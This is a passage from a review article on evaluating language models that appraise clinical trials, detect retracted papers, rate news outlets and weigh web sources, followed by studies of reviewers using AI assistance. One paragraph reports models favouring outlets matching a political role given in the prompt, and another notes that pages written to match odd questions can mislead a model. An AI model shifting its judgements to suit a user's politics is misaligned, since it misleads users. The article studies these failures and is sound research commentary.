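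The benchmark's rule for that domain may be wrong. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew the treatment, that no deviations arose because of the trial setting, and that the analysis was appropriate, and it rated the domain "low". Huang and colleagues mark this as an error because their rule gives "some concerns" for those answers, but Cochrane's guidance gives "low". If they applied their stricter rule throughout, they penalised models for following Cochrane's guidance. This may not be the whole explanation, because ratings derived from the benchmark's rule matched the experts' ratings in this domain more often than Gemini's own did (68% against 56%).

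The check on overall ratings is also stricter than RoB 2. In another example, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated four domains "some concerns" and the result "high" overall. RoB 2 allows this, but Huang and colleagues count it as a failure. A model can therefore score 100% on this measure only if it never raises the overall rating in this way.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is less certain than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues excluded responses that their software could not read, even after retries, which left 554 of the 626 assessments for this model and 625 for Gemini 3 Flash. If unreadable responses count as failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 39.9% for the whole chain and Gemini 3 Flash scores 38.3%.

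### Blind guesses and reasoning failures

In the second part of LogiMed-RoB, the model reads a short extract of numbered sentences from a trial report, lists those that bear on a domain and rates the domain. Huang and colleagues score the list by dividing the number of sentences it shares with a reference list by the number on at least one of the two lists. They count the model as having found the evidence if it scores at least 0.8.

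The "blind guess rate" is the share of all answers in which the rating was right but the overlap was below 0.8. It ranged from 32% to 48%. The "reasoning failure rate" is the share of answers with an overlap of at least 0.8 in which the rating was wrong. It ranged from 19% to 40%. Huang and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right rating from general knowledge learned in training rather than from the text.

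The overlap threshold of 0.8 is too strict to support that conclusion. If the reference list has one sentence and the model cites that sentence and one other, the overlap is 0.5, so a correct rating counts as a blind guess. When the reference list has three sentences or fewer, only an identical list passes. Gemini 3 Flash's blind guess rate was 46% at a threshold of 0.8 and 3% at 0.1, so more than nine in ten of its "blind guesses" at 0.8 cited at least one reference sentence.

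Some reference lists are doubtful too. For a trial that compared two drugs for a blistering skin disease, the reference list for missing outcome data contains a single sentence, which gives the recruitment target of 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited two sentences that explain how the investigators filled in missing data and which patients they analysed. These are clearly more relevant, but because they aren't on the list, the model's correct rating counts as a blind guess.

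The way the lists were made may explain such cases. Huang and colleagues took 713 of their 1,048 items from a dataset called RoBIn and the other 335 from RoBBR, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). According to that paper, RoBIn's developers picked out supporting sentences with software that matches texts by similarity of meaning. When Wang, Cao and colleagues tested a system of that type, its kappa with human annotators was only 0.30, compared with 0.73 between two teams of annotators. For RoBBR, they used GPT-4 to match sentences to reviewers' explanations, and GPT-4's kappa with the annotators was 0.71.

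The reasoning failure rate has a different weakness, because the right sentence may not be enough to settle the rating. For a diabetes drug trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reference both cited a sentence describing the study as open-label, meaning that people knew which treatment was given. The model rated the risk from lack of blinding "high" and the experts rated it "low". The outcomes included blood measurements, which knowing the treatment would hardly affect, but the cited sentence doesn't mention them. When Huang and colleagues gave one model only the reference sentences, it was 61% accurate, compared with 64% when it had the whole extract.

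Guessing is still a real possibility. The accuracy figures for each category imply that 751 of the 1,048 reference ratings were "low", so an assessor who always answered "low" would be right 72% of the time, more often than that model. Removing or reversing the key sentence and checking whether the rating changed would test for guessing more directly.

### How far people agree on the relevant passage

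Human experts often choose different passages too. For RoBuster, a collection of 41 physiotherapy and rehabilitation trials, two experts highlighted the text that answered each RoB 2 question. In earlier work on ten trials, two annotators' highlights overlapped by an average of 10.9%, where 100% means exactly the same words. Dhrangadhariya and colleagues then drew up flowcharts to guide annotators on where to look and how much to mark. On nine other trials, the overlap rose to 28.0%, but it was still zero for 11 of the 22 questions.

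Part of the rise came from specifying how much text to highlight. For the question about differences between the groups at the start of a trial, overlap rose from 20% to 91% when annotators followed the flowchart's instruction to mark the whole table of patient characteristics. A flowchart could not raise overlap in this way for questions such as whether missing data probably depended on the outcome, because trial reports rarely contain a passage that answers them.

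When the experts judged whether outcome data were available for nearly everyone, their answers matched in eight of the nine trials, but the text they highlighted overlapped by only 40%. A paper may give the same numbers in the text, a table and a flow diagram, so experts can agree on an answer while highlighting different parts of the paper. LogiMed-RoB's measure could therefore make one of these experts look as if they were guessing blindly.

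In one case, two annotators highlighted the same participant numbers in a flow diagram, but one answered "yes" to the question about complete data and the other answered "no". The team later set a threshold of 95%, which makes answers more consistent but is stricter than RoB 2, whose developers reject any fixed threshold.

The human reference was sometimes wrong. In another trial, the expert had marked the wrong text, GPT-3.5 found the passage that described the analysis, and the team corrected the reference.

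### Finding the evidence and interpreting it

RoBBR tests how well a model finds evidence separately from how well it interprets it. In one task, the model picks the few sentences in a paper that cover the points in a Cochrane reviewer's explanation. In another, it chooses the correct explanation from seven options. In the main task, it rates the risk of bias. Wang, Cao and colleagues score these ratings with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights all rating categories equally.

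| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sentences (share of points covered) | 47.5% | 39.2% |
| Choosing the explanation (accuracy) | 47.2% | 59.9% |
| Rating risk of bias (macro-F1) | 42.1% | 41.9% |

GPT-4o and Claude were practically equal on the final rating, although GPT-4o was better at finding evidence and Claude was better at interpreting it. These 2024 models are long out of date, but the result shows that testing the steps separately can reveal differences that don't appear in the final rating.

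Wang, Cao and colleagues then had the models rate trials using only selected sentences. Even with the reference sentences, which supported the reviewer's explanation, GPT-4o scored only 46% and Claude 49%. GPT-4o scored 40% with sentences it had selected itself and 32% with Claude's. Better evidence helped, though the margins of error are wide (5 to 8 points either way).

In LogiMed-RoB, giving the model only the reference sentences slightly lowered its accuracy. Without that restriction, the model read a short extract, whereas RoBBR's models had to search a whole paper. Finding the relevant sentences is probably the harder part of the task when the document is long.

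### What automatically optimised prompts gained

Some errors could come from poor prompts. In *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) replaced hand-written prompts with ones produced by a program called GEPA. It tries a prompt on worked examples, has a second model comment on the mistakes, and revises the prompt. They used 30 examples for each of RoB 1's seven domains, then tested the prompts on 100 trials from ten published meta-analyses.

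On the same trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a median accuracy of 59% with the optimised prompts and 38%, 42% and 49% with three hand-written prompts from earlier studies. The optimised prompts improved accuracy most for sequence generation, where it reached 79%, and selective reporting, where it reached 78%.

The comparison put the older prompts at a disadvantage. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues wrote their prompt for RoB 2, but Li and colleagues scored it against RoB 1 ratings. The other two prompts require answers such as "definitely yes" and "probably yes". Lai and colleagues, who wrote one of these prompts, had counted both answers as low risk, but Li and colleagues counted "probably yes" as "unclear".

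The gain in selective reporting means little. The published reviews had rated 89 of the 100 trials "low" in that domain, so always answering "low" would have scored 89%, and Claude's kappa there was close to zero. On missing data, the optimised prompts scored 39%, against 55% to 68% for the hand-written ones.

In most of the remaining errors, the model's rating was "unclear". One paper mentioned "pre-labelled envelopes" but not whether they were sealed or opaque. The published review rated concealment "low" and the model rated it "unclear", and Li and colleagues agreed with the model. Their method keeps a full record of how each prompt was produced, and rating a paper cost less than six US cents. But the program learns from human ratings, so, like RobotReviewer, it can learn the mistakes in them.

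### Letting code apply the rules

A model that contradicts its own answers does not need a better prompt for that step. It can answer the signalling questions and leave the ratings to a short program that applies RoB 2's rules. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches, this time measuring accuracy against the experts' domain ratings:

| Model | Model rates the domain | Code derives the rating from the model's answers |
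|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 66% |
| GPT 5.1 | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 58% |

The weaker models improved most, because their own ratings often did not follow from their answers. Huang, Lai and colleagues likewise found that a spreadsheet improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, though mostly on trials where every reference rating was "high".

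Another set of figures from LogiMed-RoB conflicts with this table. It lists 805 domain ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro in which either the model's own rating or the derived one was correct, but not both. The two ratings must differ in all 805 cases, yet the consistency score implies that they differed in only about 343. The same figures would also make the model's own ratings 17 percentage points *more* accurate than the derived ones. Huang and colleagues use these figures to argue that strong models are often right for the wrong reasons, but that claim is unreliable until someone resolves the conflict.

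Applying the rating rules with fixed code prevents three kinds of error: answering questions that should be skipped, giving a domain a rating that contradicts the answers, and giving an overall rating better than the worst domain. It also lets a reviewer trace a disputed rating to the answer that caused it. But code cannot correct a wrong answer. Even with code applying the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy ranged from 63% to 84% across domains. If its errors in different domains were independent, it would get all five domains right for only about 17% of results.

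*ROBoto2* shows how wrong answers can accumulate even when code applies the rules. Its dataset covers 521 trials in children, 245 of which experts assessed without AI help. On those 245, the best of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.71 out of 1 on the signalling questions (micro-F1) when given the whole paper, and 0.60 when given only the paragraph that a search program ranked most relevant. For the other 276 trials, experts corrected a model's suggested answers. The automated system rated 101 of these trials at high risk of bias without the corrections, compared with 47 after them.

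The developers blame excessive caution in the stronger models, which often answered "no information" when the experts had found an answer. That may not explain the results on the 101 trials, since the version the experts used ran on GPT-3.5, which almost never gave that answer. The experts' answers were also an imperfect standard. When two of them separately assessed 20 trials with the tool, their agreement had a kappa of 0.40, even though both could see the model's suggestions. One tended to be stricter than the other, and they reached full agreement only after discussion.

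When a signalling question calls for judgement, code can only pass that judgement on. Assessors may override a proposed rating, so a program should allow this and record the change and the reason for it.

The program can contain mistakes, and it will repeat them for every trial. The apparent error in LogiMed-RoB's rule for deviations is an example. Developers can catch such errors by running every possible combination of answers through their code and comparing the results with Cochrane's RoB 2 spreadsheet.

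## Experiments with retracted papers, news outlets and web pages

In the tests so far, the model had a checklist of weaknesses to look for. Most people who use AI systems don't supply one. They ask about a topic, and the system has to recognize that a journal has withdrawn a paper, that a news outlet is unreliable or that a web page is wrong. It can fail because it lacks the relevant fact, because it has the fact but doesn't use it, or because the source's wording sways it. These failures need different remedies. Access to a database of retractions, for example, would supply a missing fact but would not help a model that overlooks a retraction notice it has already read.

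### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or formally withdraw, published papers for several reasons. Fraud and serious mistakes undermine a paper's findings, but plagiarism or publishing the same work twice may not.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed papers in September 2024. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had drawn corrections, warnings or public criticism. The researchers asked the model 30 times to score each paper's quality on the four-star scale used in British research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

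Timing explains little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers first came under serious criticism after the model's training data ended. But the researchers removed retraction labels from the titles and did not ask about retraction, so the test cannot show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it. For two further papers, the team mistakenly submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and the average scores fell to 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model evidently responded to the notices, although they also contained no research that could earn a high score.

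The team then extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. In two-thirds of the answers, the model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. It endorsed a claim about the earliest known cheetah species that rests on a single forged fossil and comes from a paper retracted in 2012. Its answers about most of the other claims are harder to interpret, because a claim from a retracted paper can still be true and the team did not test claims from sound papers for comparison. The model consistently cast doubt on five claims, three of them about COVID-19, which had been the subject of intense public debate.

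In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) took 161 of the papers, all retracted before October 2023, and directly asked three models without web access whether the journal had retracted each one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B answered "yes" for 18%, Google's Gemma 3 for 16% and DeepSeek R1 for 12%. For 125 of the 161, no model answered "yes".

The "yes" answers were informative. All three models answered "yes" for the same 14 papers, when fewer than one such match would be expected by chance. They also wrongly answered "yes" only 28 times when Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted. However, the reasons they gave for the retractions were usually wrong, so they seem to have loosely associated the papers with problems but retained few of the details.

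For most of the papers, then, the models probably lacked the information or could not connect it to the title. The prompt may have made them look worse by telling them to answer from the title and abstract. A common explanation for "no" was that the text did not mention a retraction, so a model could have had the information without using it. The models mostly detected explicit labels. Three papers in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models got eight of nine answers right when given the full text.

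Another experiment produced many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which ones journals had retracted. The list contained 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers.

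The difference suggests that the chatbots partly judged papers by their author's record. The question also implied that some of the papers were retracted, which may have encouraged guessing. Even the lower error rate would produce four or five false alarms in a list of 100 sound references, quite possibly more than the number of retracted papers in an ordinary list. When the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to vague warnings such as "worth double-checking".

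An assistant that can search the web can look up retractions, so it doesn't need to remember them. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most cited retracted papers and five very recently retracted ones. For each paper, the researchers requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

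| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in the overview or list without a warning | Repeated questions with a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

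The three tools at the bottom are the ones marketed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that miss later retractions, but they did not test this.

An overview counted as correct if it left the retracted paper out, so a low figure in the middle column does not mean that a tool recognised the problem. Copilot had the fewest errors there, but for nine more papers it got the summary, the retraction status or the reason wrong. The scoring was strict, since "heavily criticised" counted as wrong when the paper was retracted. The experiment does not show whether a tool never looked up a paper's status or found it and did not report it. Fifteen papers are also too few to rank the general-purpose tools reliably, and companies have since replaced most of the models behind them.

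### Fabricated trials and authenticity checks

It can take years for someone to expose a problem with a paper, and until then there is no retraction to look up. A risk-of-bias rating offers little protection in the meantime, because raters assume that the trial happened. Some signs of fabrication can improve the rating. In the invented back-pain trial, all 200 patients returned the questionnaire after three months, which earned a "low" rating for missing data. Someone checking whether the trial was genuine would question why no patients dropped out.

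According to the *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, systematic reviewers do not usually consider whether trials contain false data. The finished tool, which Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present, gives them 21 checks for doing so:

| Domain | Number of checks | Examples of what reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | Retractions, expressions of concern, notices about the team's other studies |
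| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Late or missing registration, implausibly fast recruitment |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, manipulated images |
| Results | 11 | Implausible patient characteristics or dropout, impossible averages, numbers that differ between text and tables |

Suppose 20 patients rate their pain in whole numbers, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. That mean is impossible, because the ratings would have to add up to 69.4, and whole numbers always add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50.

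One such error could be a typing mistake, so INSPECT-SR has no formula for turning answers into a rating of "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns", and its developers stress that it is not a test for fraud. They advise reviewers to apply it before assessing risk of bias and to exclude trials that raise serious concerns. In user testing, it took a median of 45 minutes per trial, on top of the half-hour or so that a RoB 2 assessment can take.

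Some of the work looks suitable for automation. Software can check averages and compare numbers across a paper, and a model with web access could search for retraction notices and compare a paper with its registry entry. Judging whether one clinic could have recruited so many patients in three months takes knowledge of the field. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a funded project exploring how language models could help with INSPECT-SR.

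Asking a model to find problems in general is a poor substitute for specific checks. Thelwall also asked his three models whether published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. The answer was "yes" for between 58% and nearly 100% of the papers, depending on the model and the journal. Thelwall checked 30 papers by hand and found only two with a claimed error that seemed plausible and potentially serious. The share of "yes" answers varied much more between models than between journals, so the answers mostly reflected each model's general tendency to report errors.

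Reputation is another shortcut for judging papers. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), a project on detecting papers that should be retracted, prompts models to consider the journal's standing and whether the authors have a history of misconduct. INSPECT-SR also includes a check on the team's other studies, and a bad record is a sensible reason to examine a paper more closely. But the chatbots' treatment of Boldt's sound papers shows that a model can judge a paper on that record alone. A good reputation can also mislead, since respected journals publish fabricated work too.

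Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retraction, the obvious reference standard, to test how well AI systems judge authenticity. Journals decide somewhat arbitrarily which papers to retract, so a system that raises concerns about an unretracted paper may have found a problem the journal missed, yet the test would count this as a false alarm.

### How closely models and experts agree on news outlets

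Several organisations rate whole news outlets instead of individual articles. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, each with a score from 0 to 100 based on a fixed set of criteria. Such ratings are expensive to produce, so researchers have tested whether language models can provide them.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, updated February 2025) tested nine models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024. The models received only the web addresses of 7,523 outlets and rated each outlet's credibility from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if they had no knowledge of it. The experiment therefore measured what the models had retained from training.

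Yang and Menczer compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two raters rank the outlets in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On the 3,077 outlets that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.50 between a model and the human experts, but 0.79 between two models. The models probably learned from much the same text, including descriptions of the outlets, so they can share mistakes. If three chatbots give a user the same answer about an outlet, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters.

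Missing knowledge explains some of the errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Each company's larger models more often declined to rate an outlet, while its smaller ones more often rated outlets without identifying them correctly. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, by Prama and Islam, reports the same pattern for the country's 20 most popular outlets. However, Yang and Menczer found no clear link between an outlet's popularity and how well the models' ratings matched the experts', so obscurity cannot explain all the errors.

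#### Political lean

To measure the models' political lean, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each outlet from the model's. They then compared these differences between American outlets shared on Twitter mostly by Democrats and those shared mostly by Republicans. Seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini, were more generous to the left-leaning outlets by a statistically significant margin. The published figures give the statistical significance of each model's difference but not its size.

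The models' political lean was easy to change through the prompt. All nine favoured right-leaning outlets when told that they identified as Republicans. When told that they were Independents, their ratings were closer to the experts' than when they were given no political role. An assistant that adapts to its user's politics could therefore tell users with different politics to believe different outlets.

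In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 outlets' homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also labelled 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. Reliable right-leaning outlets received the "unreliable" label substantially more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left.

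Surface features may have contributed to these errors. Loru and colleagues asked the models which words on the homepage had decided the rating. Common answers included "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable outlets, and "local news" for reliable ones. NewsGuard assesses, among other things, whether an outlet corrects its mistakes. A homepage cannot show this, so a model that relies on the text has to use substitutes such as tone and topic. But the keywords are the models' own explanations and may not be what produced the ratings. A homepage also normally carries the outlet's name, so the models could have drawn on what they had learned about the outlet in training.

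In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) report much closer agreement with experts. They asked GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 and Mixtral to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets by name. The models' ratings had correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates outlets. The sample was small and covered mostly well-known outlets, so the higher correlations do not show that these models are better than the ones Yang and Menczer tested.

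The models may also have learned the expert ratings in training. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that the training data of two of the three models included the ratings, because 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations and 0.04% of Llama's named one of the rating sources. Naming a source shows some familiarity with it, but not that the model had memorised particular scores. A model could also have memorised scores without naming their source.

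Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared expert ratings with opinion surveys. For American outlets, the experts' credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' views and −0.47 with Republicans'. The researchers suggest that models may seem to lean left because they follow the experts. This cannot explain the lean Yang and Menczer found, because they had already subtracted the experts' ratings.

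The models' correlations with public opinion are puzzling. Llama's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' ratings, and the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with those of Independents, but the correlation between Llama and Independents was −0.05. If both Llama figures came from the same Llama ratings, the second could not be lower than about 0.25. The researchers changed the rating scale to match each survey, so either Llama ranked the outlets quite differently when the question changed, or at least one of the figures is wrong.

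#### Agreement among human experts

Human experts seem to agree much more about news outlets than about trials. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of outlets. The researchers combined the sets into the list of 11,520 outlets from which Yang and Menczer took their reference ratings.

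The contrast with trials arises partly from how agreement was measured. A rank correlation ignores whether one organisation scores every outlet more harshly than another, whereas kappa would count this as disagreement wherever it changed an outlet's category. The outlets also range from international news agencies to conspiracy sites, which makes them easier to rank than a set of trials that all passed peer review. In the study by Loru and colleagues, the models likewise matched Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of the outlets it rated high or low. They differed over the middle category, where GPT-4o mini called 75% of the outlets unreliable and Gemini 52%.

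Even so, noise in human ratings explains less of the disagreement between models and experts here than in trial appraisal. If several teams of experts rank outlets similarly and a model's ranking has a correlation of only 0.50 with theirs, most of the gap probably comes from the model. The experts could still share a bias, as reviewers trained together can, and the Republicans surveyed would presumably say the experts do.

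### Which web pages sway a model

A model that answers questions from search results has to choose between pages that disagree, usually without being asked to rate them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested how early models made that choice. Wan and colleagues collected contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and real web pages that supported each answer. A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose an answer. They repeated this with many pairings, in both orders, and calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

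They then edited the "yes" paragraphs to see which changes raised the win rate. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Making the paragraph more obviously relevant raised the win rate substantially, even when the only change was a new opening line stating that the text was about the question.

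That opening line adds no evidence, so the models were clearly influenced by a surface feature. It is less of a fault that references did not influence them. Another language model had added the references, so they were not a sign that the original author had done careful research, and the models being tested could not look them up. A person would have been wrong to find the edited version more convincing.

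Wan and colleagues also did not show the models the web address, publication date or page headings, and told them to use only the text provided. A model that could distinguish a cancer agency's site from a sweetener manufacturer's therefore had no opportunity to do so. The result is little evidence of whether the models knew about sources or would have used that knowledge. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are long out of date.

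When Wan and colleagues showed a model one paragraph at a time and asked it to rate how convincing each was, the ratings had little relation to the paragraphs' win rates. The model's stated opinion of a source was therefore a poor guide to how much that source influenced its answers. Tests that only collect ratings, including most of those on trials and news outlets, do not measure that influence.

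Choosing sources by relevance is most dangerous when few reliable pages address a question. Yang and Menczer recall that in 2024 Google's AI search summaries recommended eating rocks, which Google blamed on low-quality sources. Few reliable pages discuss how many rocks to eat, so the pages that best match the question are likely to be bad ones. Anyone who wants to mislead a model can exploit this by publishing pages that closely match an unusual question.

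Wan and colleagues and Yang and Menczer both suggest giving the model information about a source's credibility along with its text. This could help with conspiracy sites and obscure outlets. But the 15 papers that Labenbacher and colleagues used included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on bowel disease and developmental disorders in children, which appeared in *The Lancet*. A credibility rating would not have helped there, because *The Lancet* is a reputable journal. The model would also need to be told whether the paper itself had been retracted.

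## Studies of reviewers working with AI assistance

A reviewer usually sees the model's rating and can change it, so the model's accuracy alone does not predict how accurate the final rating will be.

Suppose 20 trials in a review have a serious flaw. A reviewer working alone would miss 4 of them, and a model would miss 8. If she checks the model's ratings with her usual care, and the flaws it missed are no harder for her to spot than the others, she will miss a fifth of those 8, or one or two. If she accepts the model's ratings without checking, she will miss all 8, twice as many as she would have missed alone. A more accurate model doesn't remove this risk, because a reviewer who has just checked 30 correct ratings has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and may stop opening the papers.

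Some evidence from peer review links AI assistance to higher ratings. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. Scores in those reviews were about 0.14 higher than in human reviews of the same papers. The difference is small, and reviewers who chose to use AI may have been more generous anyway.

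### The randomised trial of RobotReviewer

The strongest evidence on assisted appraisal comes from a randomised trial of an older system, RobotReviewer, reported in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (Arno and colleagues, 2022). Review teams used RobotReviewer within Covidence, an online platform for systematic reviews, between February 2018 and May 2020. Two reviewers rated each study. One of them, chosen by simple randomisation, got a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, and the other got a blank form. Reviewers did not know which form they would get until they started work.

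Reviewers with the prefilled form were accurate in 88.8% of assessments, and those with the blank form in 90.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.3 percentage points worse with RobotReviewer to 6.5 points better. The investigators concluded that assistance was non-inferior, meaning that any loss of accuracy was smaller than the margin they were prepared to accept. That margin must have been at least 9.3 points, because the interval extends that far. This is generous, because unassisted reviewers were wrong only 9.8% of the time and a loss of 9.3 points would nearly double their errors.

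The trial did not establish whether RobotReviewer saves time. Assessments with the tool were 1.4 minutes shorter on average, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2 minutes shorter to 2.4 minutes longer. Only 7 of the 15 teams completed the trial, assessing 145 studies in total, and the teams that dropped out may have had more trouble with the tool.

An accuracy of about 90% is much higher than the usual agreement between separate teams, which suggests that the reference standard was each team's own final rating. If so, the trial could not detect some harmful effects of assistance, because a reviewer who adopted a wrong suggestion and then persuaded her colleague would have counted as accurate.

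Reviewers probably did not accept the suggestions blindly. In an earlier comparison, RobotReviewer alone matched human ratings only 65% of the time. If it performed similarly in this trial, the reviewers must have overruled many of its suggestions, which would also explain why they saved so little time. However, the people running the project had an interest in the outcome. *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*, an early abstract by Arno, Elliott and colleagues, lists Covidence as Arno's affiliation, and two of the co-authors, Iain Marshall and Byron Wallace, developed RobotReviewer.

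The trial provides little evidence about language models. RobotReviewer only proposes a rating and points to passages in the paper, whereas a language model can also write a fluent argument for each rating. Reading that argument could help a reviewer notice a flaw, or lead her to abandon a correct judgement. Reviewers who assessed RobotReviewer's suggestions well might do worse when a suggestion comes with a plausible explanation.

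Arranging a comparison with unassisted work can be difficult. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, wanted to compare RobotReviewer with fully manual assessment in two ongoing reviews, but neither project leader was interested in a manual arm. They instead compared two ways of using RobotReviewer and judged its accuracy by how the reviewers corrected it, so a wrong suggestion that nobody corrected counted as accurate.

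### What people correct in a language model's drafts

No randomised trial of risk-of-bias appraisal with and without a language model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the nearest equivalent, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested assistance with data extraction, which means copying details and results from each study into a table. Their preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes how they compared AI-assisted extraction with the traditional process in six ongoing reviews and had blinded adjudicators judge the data. Researchers could use the same design for appraisal.

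Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, provide the most detailed evidence on appraisal itself. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 2, on 4,321 RoB 1 ratings from published reviews to create TRoB-1. Two clinicians used it separately on 24 trials published in 2025, which required 161 ratings across six domains. For each rating, the clinician chose a passage from the trial's paper, TRoB-1 returned a rating with a supporting quotation and a short explanation, and the clinician accepted or changed them. The reference standard was the consensus of two experienced reviewers.

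| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that matched the reference | 119 of 161 | 118 of 161 |
| Wrong drafts that the clinician corrected | 13 of 42 | 18 of 43 |
| Correct drafts that the clinician made wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong ratings left after checking | 29 | 25 |
| High-risk ratings identified before checking | 15 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| High-risk ratings identified after checking | 20 of 27 | 23 of 27 |

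The clinicians' checking clearly helped, but more than half of the wrong drafts were still wrong afterwards. The clinicians did best on the most serious errors, and neither left a high-risk judgement rated "low". Most of the remaining errors involved the "unclear" category, including some judgements that both clinicians rated "low" when the reference rating was "unclear".

The experiment had no arm in which the clinicians worked without AI, so it can't rule out that they would have done better alone. After using TRoB-1, the two clinicians agreed with each other on 77% of the ratings, whereas the two experienced reviewers had agreed on 93% before discussing them. This isn't a fair comparison, because the reviewers had settled their criteria beforehand and could consult protocols. But the drafts may have made the clinicians' ratings worse, and Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations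 could have influenced them.

The experts who used *ROBoto2* changed a larger share of the AI's output, replacing 42% of the answers that GPT-3.5 had drafted to RoB 2's signalling questions across 276 trials. On the trials that experts had assessed without AI, the same model with the same number of retrieved passages scored 0.55 or 0.70, depending on how the developers averaged the results. Keeping 58% of the drafts is therefore not an obvious sign of over-reliance, though the experts may not have kept the right ones. The developers warn of anchoring, in which seeing a draft first can pull a person's answer towards it, but they did not measure this effect.

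Their data also show why comparisons without randomisation can mislead. If the published totals are right, experts rated 109 of 245 trials (44%) as high risk without AI and 47 of 276 (17%) with it. Anchoring on the AI drafts probably doesn't explain the difference, because following the drafts alone would have put far more of the assisted trials at high risk. Only two of the five experts did the assisted assessments, and they may have been less strict than the others.

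### Which errors get through each workflow

Review teams can combine people and AI in several ways, which differ mainly in when a person first sees the AI rating.

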